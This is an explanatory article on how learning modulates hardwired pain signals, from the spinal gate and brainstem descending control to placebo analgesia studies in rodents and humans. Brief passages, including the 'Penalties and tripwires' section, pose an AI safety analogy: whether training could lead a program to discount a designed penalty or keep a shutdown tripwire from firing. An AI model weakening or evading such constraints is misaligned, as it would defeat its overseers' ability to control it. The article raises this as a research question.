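# Can learned cognition gate the hardwired aversive signals meant to constrain it?

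## What are hardwired aversive signals, and where could learning interfere?

Pain, breathlessness, hunger and nausea are aversive signals, which an animal innately avoids or reduces. A newborn does not have to learn that a burn hurts. Animals do learn most of what they later do about burns, and the learning parts of the brain can change how strongly some of these signals act. A patient who expects relief may report less pain from the same heat, and a trained diver holds her breath well past the point where a beginner gives up. This is called gating, a change in how strongly the nervous system passes a signal on, at any stage between the sensor and the behaviour that the signal should affect.

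The question also matters for AI safety, because one way to restrain a learning machine is to give it a fixed penalty or an automatic shutdown. Animals are the oldest example of a learning system with hardwired alarms. How far the comparison holds depends on how those alarms work, and a burn illustrates most of their parts.

### One burn, from skin to behaviour

When a cook picks up a pan by its hot metal handle, the heat excites nociceptors in her fingertips, sensory neurons that respond to actual or threatened tissue damage. Their impulses travel along faster A-delta fibres and slower C fibres, so a burn tends to cause two pains. *Nociception and Acute Pain* (2025) describes a brief, pricking "first pain" and then a longer, burning "second pain". Both kinds of fibre end in the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's grey matter, where the signal crosses its first synapse, or junction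 between neurons. Some gating already happens here. As van Strien and Hollmann explain in *Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025), the dorsal horn's output reflects a balance of excitation and inhibition in a local network, and inflammation or nerve injury can tip that balance until ordinary touch hurts.

One very short route out of the dorsal horn runs through a few more spinal neurons to the muscles, making the hand jerk back. In uninjured people, this withdrawal reflex begins about 50 to 70 milliseconds after a noxious stimulus to the skin, according to *Recovery of neuronal and network excitability after spinal cord injury*. Complete injury to the cord abolishes this fast response, but a slower one, at more than 100 milliseconds, replaces it, so the cord can produce a withdrawal without the brain. In *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes*, laser heat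 made the leg muscles of people with spinal cord injuries contract at around 250 milliseconds and again after more than a second, while uninjured people showed only faint responses. This suggests that an intact brain suppresses this reflex.

The other routes run up to the brain, many of them to the parabrachial complex, a cluster of neurons in the brainstem that works as a general alarm. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* cites an estimate that about 6,000 spinal neurons project there in the cat, compared with 1,500 in the better-known tract to the thalamus. The parabrachial complex passes the signal to the amygdala, which helps to form memories of threats. The thalamus, a hub deep in the brain, filters the signal and distributes it to the cortex. According to textbooks, the somatosensory cortex locates the burn, while the insula and anterior cingulate cortex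 contribute heavily to its unpleasantness. Van Strien and Hollmann call this division an oversimplification, since no region deals exclusively with pain. Descending pathways from the brain to the dorsal horn can also weaken or strengthen the incoming signal.

Nociception is the detection and relay of actual or threatened tissue damage. It includes all the signaling on the way to the brain and much of the processing inside it. Pain is the felt experience. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines it as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling one that is. Nociception and pain can each occur without the other. People shift their weight in a chair because of nociception they never feel, and an amputee can feel pain in a missing foot.

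Signals about the body's internal state, whose sensing is called interoception, follow a similar plan. When someone holds her breath, carbon dioxide builds up in her blood and makes it more acidic. Chemical sensors in the brainstem and in the carotid bodies, small organs beside the arteries of the neck, respond to the change. Brainstem circuits then drive the breathing muscles harder, whatever she intends, and a growing urge to breathe soon crowds out other thoughts. Because some of the sensors are in the brainstem, some of these signals never pass through the spinal cord. *Neurophysiological dynamics of visceral signals in emotion, self and bodily consciousness* (Camara, Filippetti and Sel, 2025) traces signals from the heart, lungs and stomach along the vagus and spinal nerves to the brainstem, then through the parabrachial nucleus and thalamus to the insula and other areas. Pain signals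 also pass through the parabrachial nucleus. One group of neurons there responds to shocks, pinches and heat, and also to substances that cause malaise and to the hormones of fullness, which is why *Calcitonin gene related peptide α is dispensable for many danger-related motivational responses* describes them as a proposed "universal danger sensor".

### Three jobs

The burn triggers a reflex in the cook, and she learns about handles from it. It also competes for control of what she does right now. If a child is standing beside the stove, she may need to carry the pan to the counter even though the pain makes her want to drop it.

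Seymour writes in *Pain* that inborn reactions occur within a few hundred milliseconds and overwhelm whatever else the animal is doing. Their strength is harmful when the reaction is wrong for the situation. *Safety out of control* describes an experiment in which squirrel monkeys were shocked for pulling at a restraint, and the shocks themselves made them pull. Holding still would have reduced the number of shocks, but the monkeys apparently could not do it.

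In Seymour's view, pain exists mainly to teach. When a child touches a hot stove, the reflex limits one burn, but the child benefits more from keeping away on later occasions. To learn this way, the child has to work out which of several earlier actions led to the pain, which is called the credit assignment problem. Seymour's solution comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an animal or program learns by trial and error from good and bad outcomes. At every step, the learner compares what it predicted with the outcome so far plus its next prediction, and uses the difference, called the prediction error, to correct itself. With repeated experience, the learner comes to predict pain from the earliest reliable warning, so a cook hesitates when she sees a handle over the flame, before she has touched anything. A prediction error also occurs when expected pain doesn't come. *Different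 brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* gives the example of a knee some weeks after surgery, when a movement that used to hurt no longer does and the patient learns that it is safe again.

Aversive signals both raise an alarm and teach, and these roles overlap but are separable in the brain, at least in mice. In *Dissociable control of unconditioned responses and associative fear learning*, Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2020) used light to switch on the parabrachial alarm neurons. The mice froze within about half a second, and when a tone came before the light, they learned to freeze at the tone. The researchers then stimulated the neurons' connections to one target at a time. Stimulating the connection to the front of the central amygdala produced a racing heart and fast breathing without freezing. Stimulating the connection to part of the thalamus produced freezing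 and contributed to learning, but did not change heart rate. No single connection reproduced the profound freezing that came from activating the whole group of neurons. An animal could therefore, in principle, lose much of its ability to learn from the signal and still keep much of its immediate alarm response.

Some people are born unable to feel pain. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin and colleagues, 2010) describes three girls from a Bedouin family in Israel with a fault in Nav1.7, a channel protein that nociceptors need to start an impulse. The girls had normal intelligence and could feel light touch and a pin prick, but they had burn scars, missing toes, and fractures that showed up as a swollen shoulder or a limp. All three had bitten off the tips of their tongues. A British girl with other mutations in the same gene chewed her fingers when she was teething, with no sign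 of distress. At four she broke a bone in her foot, and doctors took weeks to X-ray it, partly because it did not seem to hurt. By the age of five she had stopped biting her fingers, because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. Knowledge can evidently substitute for the pain signal, but here it did so for one danger, after the injuries had begun and with other people's help. Other sensory information does not replace the signal. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* reports that people with a different genetic form of the condition can tell warm from cool, but cannot tell when food is hot enough to burn them.

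Congenital insensitivity removes all three functions of pain at once, so it cannot show how much of the damage comes from losing the teaching function. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) gives a rough idea by simulating 2,000 floor layers whose knees wear out at different, unknown rates. With a pain-like signal and a memory of which tasks had hurt, the average age at which they stopped working rose from 55.2 to 59.6. With the signal but no memory beyond the day, it rose by only one year, because workers went back to the damaging, well-paid task each time the pain faded. The result depends on the setting. In the same paper, a simulated care robot lasted 323 months with the signal and 51 without it, but memory shortened its service by 34 months.

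### Five stages where learning could interfere

The sensors, reflexes and alarm relays are inborn. Experience can tune them, but an animal does not need experience to have them. Predictions ("that handle will burn me"), plans and meanings are learned. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws a similar line between a "steering subsystem" and a "learning subsystem". To examine whether the learned part can gate the inborn part, we can divide the path into five stages and consider what would happen when the cook is burned if learning interfered at each one.

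| Stage | What normally happens | What interference looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Nociceptors fire and the signal crosses the first synapse in the dorsal horn | A weaker reflex, less pain and less to learn from, as if her fingers were numb |
| Relay | The parabrachial complex and thalamus pass the signal on | Her hand still jerks back, but the alarm that follows is faint |
| Evaluation | The brain settles how bad the burn is and how much it matters | She notices the heat and minds it less |
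| Learning | The burn changes what she predicts and avoids | It hurts as much as ever, and tomorrow she grabs the handle again |
| Action | The pain competes with her other goals | It hurts, she knows it will blister, and she carries the pan to the counter anyway |

The stages are a simplification, since the brain runs them partly in parallel and interference at an early stage changes every later one. Interference at the last stage is the most ordinary kind. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) used data from 29 healthy men who held a hand in ice water and could take it out whenever they liked. They kept it in for 185 seconds on average, which can be explained without supposing that the water had stopped hurting.

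Suppose the cook rates her burn at four out of ten, after rating the same burn at seven yesterday. The drop could come from weaker entry, a quieter relay, a belief that the burn is harmless, or, since giving a rating is itself an action, a wish to look tough in front of the kitchen staff. A failure at the learning stage might not change the rating at all. Ratings can also differ from reflexes. *Automated Nociceptive Withdrawal Reflex Measurements Reveal Normal Reflex Thresholds* describes patients with fibromyalgia, a disorder of widespread chronic pain, who give raised pain ratings but have normal reflex thresholds. Seymour separates the sensing of damage from the internal signal that drives learning, and leaves open whether felt pain is that signal or only related to it. If it is only related, a person could honestly report less pain while the learning signal stayed at full strength. To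 locate an effect, researchers have to add other measurements, such as reflexes, recordings from the spinal cord and brain, and tests of what the person avoids afterwards.

### Pain noticed but not minded

People with pain asymbolia can still detect painful stimuli, but they lose the aversion to them and, with it, most of the protective behavior that detection normally supports. In 1928 the physicians Schilder and Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp from dull anywhere on her body, yet reacted hardly or not at all when they pricked, pinched or struck her. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases since. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, quotes a report on six of these patients, who had no primary loss of sensation but did not withdraw from painful stimuli, showed no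 emotion or the wrong emotion, and seemed "incapable of learning appropriate escape or protective behaviors".

The usual explanation for asymbolia is that brain damage cuts the sensory areas off from the areas that produce distress. Gerrans compares asymbolic patients with people who had a lobotomy for chronic pain. The lobotomy patients said that their pain was as intense as before and no longer troubled them, which sounds like asymbolia, but their automatic reactions to a noxious stimulus were intact or even exaggerated. Loss of distress therefore does not by itself explain why asymbolic patients fail to pull away. The philosopher Colin Klein instead argues that asymbolic patients no longer experience the pain as their own.

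The anatomy is also in dispute. Feinstein and colleagues point out that nobody has replicated the finding of asymbolia after damage to the insula, and that the lesions in those six patients often spread into neighbouring areas. Their own patient, Roger, had lost 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and his whole amygdala to a viral infection. If those regions produce the suffering in pain, he should have suffered less. He took his hand out of the ice water after 87 seconds on average, less than half the healthy men's time, and his rating reached the top of the scale in three of four trials. His brain had had 27 years to reorganise since the infection, but the case still counts heavily against any claim that these regions are necessary for suffering. It does not count against the separation of detection from aversion, which has cleaner evidence in mice. Van Strien and Hollmann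 describe an experiment in which silencing certain neurons in the amygdala reduced the animals' emotional reactions to noxious stimuli without changing their detection of them.

### Penalties and tripwires

In reinforcement learning, a program observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward. A penalty is a negative reward for behaviour the designer does not want. Conventional systems add rewards and penalties into one total, so later gains can make up for early losses, as Mahajan, Tong and colleagues note in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (2025). A tripwire is a fixed detector that sets off an automatic response, such as a shutdown, when some condition is met, whatever the total. The question for machines is whether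 training can lead a program to act as if a penalty mattered less than its designer intended, or to keep a tripwire from firing, and at which stage between sensor and action that would happen.

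## How does the brain turn pain down at the spinal cord?

The descending pathways that can weaken a burn's signal in the dorsal horn also seem to respond to learning. A rat can learn to get pain relief from an injection of plain salt water, apparently through these pathways.

### The gate control theory

In the early 1960s, pain research had two rival theories. According to specificity theory, the skin has dedicated pain receptors with a direct pathway to a pain centre in the brain. Descartes had compared this to pulling a rope that rings a bell at the other end. According to pattern theory, no fibre is specialised, and pain results when a strong stimulus makes fibres fire intensely. Melzack and Wall (1965), in *Pain Mechanisms*, agreed that fibres are specialised but rejected the direct pathway. Surgeons had cut the supposed pathway at almost every level from nerve to cortex without permanently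 ending conditions such as phantom limb pain.

Other evidence came from behaviour. Most American soldiers wounded on the Anzio beachhead in the Second World War reported no pain, or too little to want medication. Pavlov had fed dogs immediately after shocking, burning or cutting their skin. The dogs came to salivate at the injury and showed no sign of pain, yet they howled at the same stimulus elsewhere on the body. The dogs are more relevant here because their change in response was learned and limited to one patch of skin. Neither case shows at which stage the signal weakened. Melzack and Wall argued that soldiers who felt pain without minding it would have said so, as lobotomy patients did, but the signal could still have weakened at any of several stages.

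Gate control theory placed the gate in the substantia gelatinosa, a layer of small, densely packed cells in the dorsal horn. Thick fibres, which respond to touch and vibration, and thin fibres, which include those that carry pain, both excite "transmission cells" that pass the signal on. Thick fibres also make the gelatinosa cells more active, and these cells then weaken incoming signals before they reach the transmission cells. Thin fibres make the gelatinosa cells less active, so stronger signals get through. Rubbing a bumped elbow adds thick-fibre activity, which partly closes the gate. The theory also explained why vibration eases mild pain but worsens severe pain, since thick fibres excite the transmission cells as well as closing the gate.

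Melzack and Wall also proposed that the brain helps control the gate. In their model, fast pathways carry information to the brain about what has touched the skin, and where, before slower signals arrive. Fibres descending from the brain then adjust the gate according to attention, emotion and memory. Melzack and Wall expected this control to fail against pains that rise very quickly, such as heart pain.

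Wall later recalled, in an interview reproduced by IASP (2023), that he and Melzack knew they could be wrong, "certainly in the details". Treede writes in *Gain control mechanisms in the nociceptive system* that the spinal wiring soon proved much more complex than their model. In *The gate control theory of pain mechanisms*, Wall (1978) set out to show where new knowledge required changes. He and Melzack had also expressed doubts about dedicated pain fibres, citing a search in which only 7 of 421 fibres responded exclusively to intense stimulation, but later researchers found nociceptors in large numbers.

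The prediction that stimulating thick fibres would relieve pain held up better. Treede credits it with two lasting treatments, electrical stimulation through the skin and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. Melzack and Katz consider the theory's most revolutionary contribution to be its emphasis on the brain as an active system that filters its inputs. Treede's term "gain control" describes this better than "gate", because the nervous system can raise or lower the strength of a pain signal by degrees.

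### Pain relief from an electrode

In 1969, researchers found direct evidence that the brain could suppress pain: electrically stimulating the midbrain could abolish an animal's responses to painful stimuli. The effective area was the periaqueductal gray (PAG), the grey matter around a narrow, fluid-filled canal. Researchers later confirmed this stimulation-produced analgesia in rats, cats and monkeys, as Henderson, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recount in *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia*.

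An animal that stops reacting may still be in pain, and stimulating many PAG sites also changed behaviour so strongly that the tests were hard to interpret. In the early 1980s, researchers mapping the PAG in freely moving rats found sites in its lower part where stimulation produced "pure analgesia", a higher pain threshold without strong signs of aversion. A later team injected glutamate, which excites neurons, at 331 brain sites in rats and timed how long the animals took to flick their tails away from heat or react to a hot plate. Injections at many PAG sites delayed these reactions but also made the rats run and cry out. Injections in the rostral ventromedial medulla (RVM), further down the brainstem, delayed them without the agitation. The tail flick is largely a spinal reflex, so the delay suggests that the brain was acting on the spinal cord.

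### From the cortex to the dorsal horn

Descending modulation is the brain's control of incoming pain signals. Its best-studied route runs from the PAG to the RVM and then to the dorsal horn. The upper part of this route receives fibres from the prefrontal cortex, which contributes to planning and expectation, and from the anterior cingulate cortex, insula, amygdala and hypothalamus. According to Henderson and colleagues, these higher regions control incoming signals through direct or indirect connections to the brainstem.

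The PAG consists of columns with different functions. The lateral column responds to pain an animal can escape, and stimulating it triggers fight or flight and raises blood pressure. The ventrolateral column responds to pain the animal cannot escape, such as a deep muscle ache, and stimulating it makes the animal still and withdrawn. Both columns also relieve pain, and studies from the 1970s and 1980s found that this relief depends on a synapse in the RVM.

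*Shifting the Balance* (2022) describes two kinds of neuron in the RVM with opposite effects. OFF-cells suppress the passage of pain signals through the dorsal horn, and ON-cells enhance it. When a rat's paw is on a surface that is heating up, the OFF-cells stop firing a few hundred milliseconds before the rat pulls away. Just afterwards the ON-cells begin a burst, and then the paw moves. The cells' effects on pain are causal, since blocking the OFF-cells' pause makes an animal less responsive to noxious stimuli and selectively activating ON-cells makes it more sensitive. The pause still occurs when researchers inactivate the ON-cells, so ON-cells do not cause it. Both kinds of cell respond to inputs from outside the RVM, including some from the parabrachial complex, the brainstem's alarm relay. A third group, the NEUTRAL-cells, does not respond to noxious stimuli, and its role remains unclear.

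Between stimuli, ON-cells and OFF-cells take turns firing, and a rat reacts to weaker stimuli while the ON-cells are active. Ashworth and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-timescale dynamics organize descending pain modulation*, found a cycle of about five minutes in this activity. But their rats were lightly anaesthetised, and one reviewer pointed out that drug infusion or temperature control could produce a similar rhythm.

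Several chemical systems drive this pathway, often through disinhibition, in which they inhibit a cell that was inhibiting another. The OFF-cells' pause depends on GABA, an inhibitory transmitter. Morphine and similar opioids prevent the pause, so the OFF-cells keep firing. These drugs also inhibit the ON-cells, which carry the mu-opioid receptor. An animal may then stop responding to noxious stimuli altogether. Henderson and colleagues caution that the body's own opioids probably act more locally and briefly than an injected drug.

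Pain relief from the ventrolateral PAG depends on opioids, but relief from the lateral PAG does not. In the lateral PAG, glutamate triggers the release of an endocannabinoid, one of the body's own cannabis-like molecules. The endocannabinoid reduces GABA release from the endings of inhibitory neurons, which lets the PAG's output cells activate the RVM.

Noradrenaline reaches the spinal cord by a separate pathway from the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem. There it acts on alpha-2 receptors on both the incoming nerve endings and the dorsal horn cells that receive their signals. *Descending Pain Modulation Across Pain States* (Almeida and Tavares, 2026) describes this as a major inhibitory pathway whose effect varies with the state of the wider network. Serotonin can inhibit or enhance pain signals, depending on the receptor it reaches.

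### The same system can amplify pain

The RVM has both kinds of cell, so its inputs can reduce or increase pain depending on which kind they favour. Intense fear activates OFF-cells through the amygdala and relieves pain. Mild stress, such as a puff of air in a rat's face, increases sensitivity to pain. Part of the hypothalamus that contributes to mild stress responses can produce the same increase through ON-cells. Eating shifts the balance towards OFF-cells and normally relieves pain, but blocking the RVM removes this relief.

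The cortex can turn pain up as well. Almeida and Tavares describe experiments in which activating the anterior cingulate cortex increased pain responses in the spinal cord. The effect disappeared when researchers destroyed the dorsal reticular nucleus, another brainstem region. Learning could therefore, in principle, strengthen a pain signal through one descending route and weaken it through another.

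For seconds or minutes after an injury, the ON-cell burst and OFF-cell pause make the animal respond more readily to the next stimulus, which helps it avoid further damage. If inflammation persists, ON-cells dominate during the first hours, and blocking the RVM reverses the heightened sensitivity. Some days later, both kinds of cell are active again, and blocking the RVM can make the sensitivity worse.

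In another experiment in *Shifting the Balance*, only some animals with an injured spinal nerve became hypersensitive to touch. Inactivating the RVM relieved those animals, but it made the seemingly unaffected ones hypersensitive. Apparently their spinal cords had also become sensitised, but descending inhibition had kept this from showing in their behaviour. An animal that acts as if it has recovered may therefore still have a strong pain signal that its brain is suppressing.

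### Rats that learned to get relief from salt water

Neyama, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opioidergic activation of the descending pain inhibitory system underlies placebo analgesia*, tested whether learning could engage this system. Placebo analgesia is pain relief from a treatment with no active ingredient. The researchers tied and cut two branches of the sciatic nerve in one hind leg of each rat, which left the paw hypersensitive to touch for weeks. They then pressed fine filaments against the paw and recorded how much force made the rat lift, shake or bite it.

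The researchers injected the rats with gabapentin, a painkiller, on four consecutive days, and an hour later the rats tolerated more force. On the fifth day they injected only saline, and the rats again tolerated more force. The rats had evidently learned to associate an injection with relief. Neither leftover drug nor healing explains the result, because the effect of a single dose wore off within 24 hours and the paws were still hypersensitive when tested before each day's injection.

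The researchers traced this relief to the medial prefrontal cortex, where they propose the following sequence:

1. Inhibitory cells with mu-opioid receptors normally restrain a set of neurons that run from the prefrontal cortex to the ventrolateral PAG.
2. After conditioning, the injection prompts the brain to release its own opioids in the prefrontal cortex, and these quiet the inhibitory cells.
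3. The neurons that run to the PAG, now free of this restraint, fire more and excite it.
4. The PAG activates descending inhibition, which weakens the pain signal at the spinal cord.

The evidence for the first step is direct. In slices of rat brain, the team used light to switch on the cells with opioid receptors, and inhibitory currents appeared in the neurons that project to the PAG. A drug that activates the opioid receptor cut those currents by nearly half, which supports the second step. So does the group's earlier finding that blocking mu-opioid receptors in the same region suppressed the placebo effect. After the team killed the neurons that project to the PAG, quieting the inhibitory cells no longer relieved pain, which supports the third step. The team made no recordings in the RVM or spinal cord, so the fourth step rests mainly on other researchers' established findings about the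 PAG.

On the fifth day, the researchers tested this sequence in conditioned rats in two ways. Both used a virus to give chosen neurons an artificial receptor, so that a drug called CNO could switch them on or off. The researchers injected CNO instead of saline, and the rats still received their usual cue. In one group, CNO activated the cells with opioid receptors, which should restore the restraint on the neurons running to the PAG, and the placebo relief disappeared. In another group, CNO suppressed the neurons running to the PAG, which also disrupted the relief. CNO did not interfere with the relief in control rats that had the virus without the artificial receptor.

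Both manipulations also made uninjured, unconditioned rats more sensitive to touch. The circuit therefore regulates pain in general, not only during placebo effects, and conditioning had allowed an injection to engage it.

An earlier attempt to condition placebo relief in rats with nerve injuries had failed. Neyama and colleagues attribute the failure to its complicated mixture of smells, sights, textures and other cues, which animals in chronic pain may struggle to learn. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing simple and complicated cues.

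### A different route in mice

In *Neural circuit basis of placebo pain relief*, Chen, Niehaus and colleagues (2024) taught healthy mice to expect pain relief without using a painkiller. The mice could move between two chambers with different visual patterns. For three days, the first chamber's floor was a painful 48°C and the second's was a comfortable 30°C. On the test day, both floors were at 48°C. After crossing into the second chamber, trained mice took longer than untrained mice to lick their paws, rear up or jump. The relief lasted about 45 seconds.

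Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, abolished the effect when mice received it during the test, but not when they received it only during training. This means the pain relief required opioid signaling but the learning did not. The effect was also absent outside the apparatus, where trained mice were as sensitive to pain as untrained ones. It made no difference which chamber trained mice were confined to, so the second chamber's appearance alone was apparently not enough to produce the effect.

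The neurons involved run from the front of the anterior cingulate cortex to the pontine nucleus, a relay in the brainstem that sends signals to the cerebellum. They became more active at the crossing as training progressed. Noxious heat and pinpricks did not significantly change their activity, so they seem to signal expected relief rather than pain. In brain slices from trained mice, the inhibition reaching these neurons was weaker and arrived later. Cortical output neurons were less inhibited in both these mice and Neyama's rats, but training had already weakened the inhibition in the mice, whereas opioids quieted inhibitory cells in the rats at the moment of relief.

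When Chen and colleagues silenced the pathway with light during the test, much of the placebo relief disappeared. Activating it in untrained mice made them slower to withdraw from heat and less responsive to touch. Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, showed similar activity during expected relief.

These results do not rule out the PAG route because, as Neyama and colleagues note, the mouse experiments did not test whether the ventrolateral PAG was involved. The two studies also differed in species, type of pain and whether the training used a drug. Paw withdrawal could be slower because the pontine pathway eventually feeds into the descending system, or because it changes the response to pain somewhere in the brain.

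### An inborn gate under learned control

Henderson and colleagues describe the brainstem circuits as deeply conserved in evolution and capable of powerful modulation without input from the cortex, though higher regions can influence them. We can reasonably infer from this that the circuits are inborn. Stimulating the PAG relieves pain in several species without any conditioning, and untrained rats have the anatomical connection from the prefrontal cortex to the PAG.

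Four gabapentin injections therefore enabled an injection, previously a neutral event, to activate a path that already ran from the rats' cortex to their spinal cords. Chen's mice fit this description too, but the pontine nucleus had no established role in pain, so learning may have recruited a more general circuit for prediction. Still, activating the pathway relieved pain in mice that had never been trained, which means that its effect on pain did not depend on training.

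Experience can still alter the gate itself. In animals with chronic nerve pain, OFF-cells become less active between stimuli and ON-cells become more active, so the system's resting state shifts towards amplifying pain signals. Evolution supplied the connections through which the brain can weaken or strengthen the signal, and experience affects when they operate and how they are balanced.

Learned control also seems weaker than direct control. Opioids that prevent the OFF-cells' pause can suppress pain behaviour entirely, but Chen's mice still reacted, only later and less often. Activity in the mice's cingulate neurons fell after the mice reached the second chamber and found its floor was hot too.

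## Does expecting relief shrink the pain signal or only the judgement of it?

Rats with nerve injuries can learn to get relief from an injection of salt water, apparently through a circuit that runs towards the spinal cord. People also get relief from inactive treatments, and unlike rats, they can rate their pain. But a lower rating could mean that the signal was weaker, that the brain evaluated it differently, or that the person just wanted to please the researcher. Most of the human evidence points to a change in how the brain evaluates the signal, although a few experiments have found changes as early as the spinal cord.

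### How a placebo experiment works

*Direct Evidence for Spinal Cord Involvement in Placebo Analgesia* (Eippert, Finsterbusch and colleagues, 2009) used a typical procedure with 15 healthy men. An experimenter in a white lab coat first found the temperatures that each man rated at 40, 60 and 80 on a scale from 0 (no pain) to 100 (unbearable pain). These temperatures were close together, averaging about 46.3, 46.9 and 47.4°C.

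The experimenter then applied the same inactive cream to two patches of the man's forearm, but told him that one was lidocaine, an extremely effective painkiller, and the other an inactive control. After a ten-minute wait for the "lidocaine" to work, the man expected heat at level 80 on both patches. The control patch got level 80, but the researchers secretly lowered the heat on the "lidocaine" patch to level 40, so he felt real relief and had good reason to credit the cream.

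In the test that followed, both patches received the same heat, at level 60. Ratings averaged 71 with the control cream and 52 with the placebo cream, a drop of 26%. Since the heat was equal, the difference must have come from the nervous system or from how the men used the scale.

The procedure combines suggestion (what the experimenter says about the cream) with conditioning (the experience of less pain on the treated skin). Some studies use suggestion alone.

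### Two brain-scan patterns

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of neurons. Activity in a single brain region is a poor guide to pain, because regions such as the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula also respond to emotion, and the cingulate to language and movement as well. Researchers have therefore trained statistical models to find patterns across the whole brain. A pattern assigns a weight *w* to each small volume of brain tissue. To score a new scan, researchers multiply the activity *x* in each volume by its weight and add up the results:

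score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) is a pattern of brain activity whose score rises with the strength of a painful stimulus. It does not respond to several kinds of upsetting but painless experiences, so researchers use it as a marker of nociception in the brain.

The Stimulus Intensity Independent Pain Signature (SIIPS) uses different weights, trained to predict the differences in pain ratings that stimulus strength and the NPS could not explain. Some of these weights are negative, which means that more activity in those areas goes with less pain. These areas include parts of the prefrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. In earlier experiments, the SIIPS partly accounted for how warning cues and a feeling of control affected pain.

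Neither pattern measures the signal in the spinal cord. Both work better in some people than in others, and a placebo could rearrange brain activity without changing the score. The SIIPS is also less well validated as a measure specific to pain, so a lower score could partly reflect a change in mood or attention.

### A test with 392 people

*Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* (Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues, 2024) is the largest single imaging study of placebo analgesia. Its 392 participants came from a group of twins in Colorado. The researchers called the placebo cream "Prodicaine" and showed participants invented ratings in which earlier volunteers reported less pain with it. They then conditioned participants by secretly lowering the heat on the treated skin, as Eippert's group had done. In the scanner, participants received heat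 at 46.5, 47 or 47.5°C on some trials and pressure of 6, 7 or 8 kg/cm² on others. Because the conditioning had used only heat, the pressure trials tested whether relief would carry over to another kind of pain.

The effect did carry over. The cream lowered ratings of heat pain by 0.53 standard deviations (*d* = 0.53) and ratings of pressure pain by 0.34. The NPS hardly changed, with *d* = 0.04 for heat and −0.02 for pressure. The SIIPS fell by 0.19 for heat and 0.15 for pressure.

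The spread of values used to calculate *d* includes measurement noise, which makes it hard to compare ratings with brain scans. A better method is to compare the effect on each measure with how much that measure changed when the stimulus became stronger. The table gives the study's estimates on a standardised scale.

| Measure | 1°C more heat | Placebo cream, heat | 2 kg/cm² more pressure | Placebo cream, pressure |
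|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | +0.41 | −0.36 | +0.20 | −0.24 |
| NPS | +0.25 | −0.03 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| SIIPS | +0.18 | −0.13 | +0.19 | −0.11 |

The cream lowered heat ratings almost as much as lowering the temperature by one degree would have. Its estimated effect on the NPS was equivalent to only about an eighth of a degree and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its effect on the SIIPS was larger in degrees, but measuring in degrees exaggerates that effect because the SIIPS's developers designed it to respond as little as possible to stimulus strength.

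A non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The heat data were about 23 times as probable if the cream had no effect on the NPS as if it had one, and the pressure data 28 times. These numbers depend on the effect size the researchers assume in advance, but other reasonable assumptions also favoured no effect. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.15, so it could have missed a smaller one.

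The researchers also examined seven regions that respond to nociception, including the PAG and parts of the thalamus and insula. The cream did not reduce activity in any of them during heat. During pressure, it increased activity in all except the PAG, even though participants reported less pain. Nobody had predicted these increases. One possible explanation is that the brain expected little pain and registered the mismatch when more arrived. Another is that fear of pain normally suppresses nociception somewhat, and the cream removed the fear. The researchers tested neither explanation, and the increases depended partly on how they set up their statistical model.

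### Does the wish to please explain it?

Participants who believe in a cream may give lower pain ratings because they think the experimenter wants them to. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues respond that their effect was no larger than in other studies, but this is weak evidence because volunteers in those studies could have felt the same pressure. The fall in the SIIPS is stronger evidence, since people do not choose their brain activity in the way they choose a rating.

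The best evidence comes from an experiment with naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids. In *Activation of the Opioidergic Descending Pain Control System Underlies Placebo Analgesia*, Eippert, Bingel and colleagues (2009) conditioned volunteers over two days to expect relief from a placebo cream, then injected them with either naloxone or saline. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had received which. The injection came just before the test, so both groups had formed the same expectations. The placebo cream lowered pain ratings by 36% in the saline group but only 10% in the naloxone group. With the control cream, the two groups' ratings were almost identical, so naloxone had not just made the heat more painful. There is also no obvious reason why naloxone would remove a wish to please the experimenters. Most of the relief in this experiment evidently depended on the body's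 own opioids.

### What pooling the studies adds

Zunhammer's group had already combined data from 603 healthy people in 20 imaging studies. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues report that, in these data, placebo treatment lowered pain ratings by 0.66 standard deviations and the NPS by 0.08. The change in the NPS was statistically significant in the combined data, but in only three of the 20 individual studies. This fits the Colorado result well, because an effect of 0.08 is too small for a study of 392 people to detect reliably, and far too small to account for the relief.

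In *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*, Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues (2021) then searched the same people's scans point by point. Placebo treatment changed activity by less than 0.2 standard deviations everywhere, while painful stimulation changed it by more than 0.8 in some places. Placebo treatment reliably decreased activity in the right insula, the cerebellum and an area near the habenula, a small structure beside the thalamus. Increases in the prefrontal cortex varied widely between studies, which suggests that different placebo procedures work through partly different brain systems.

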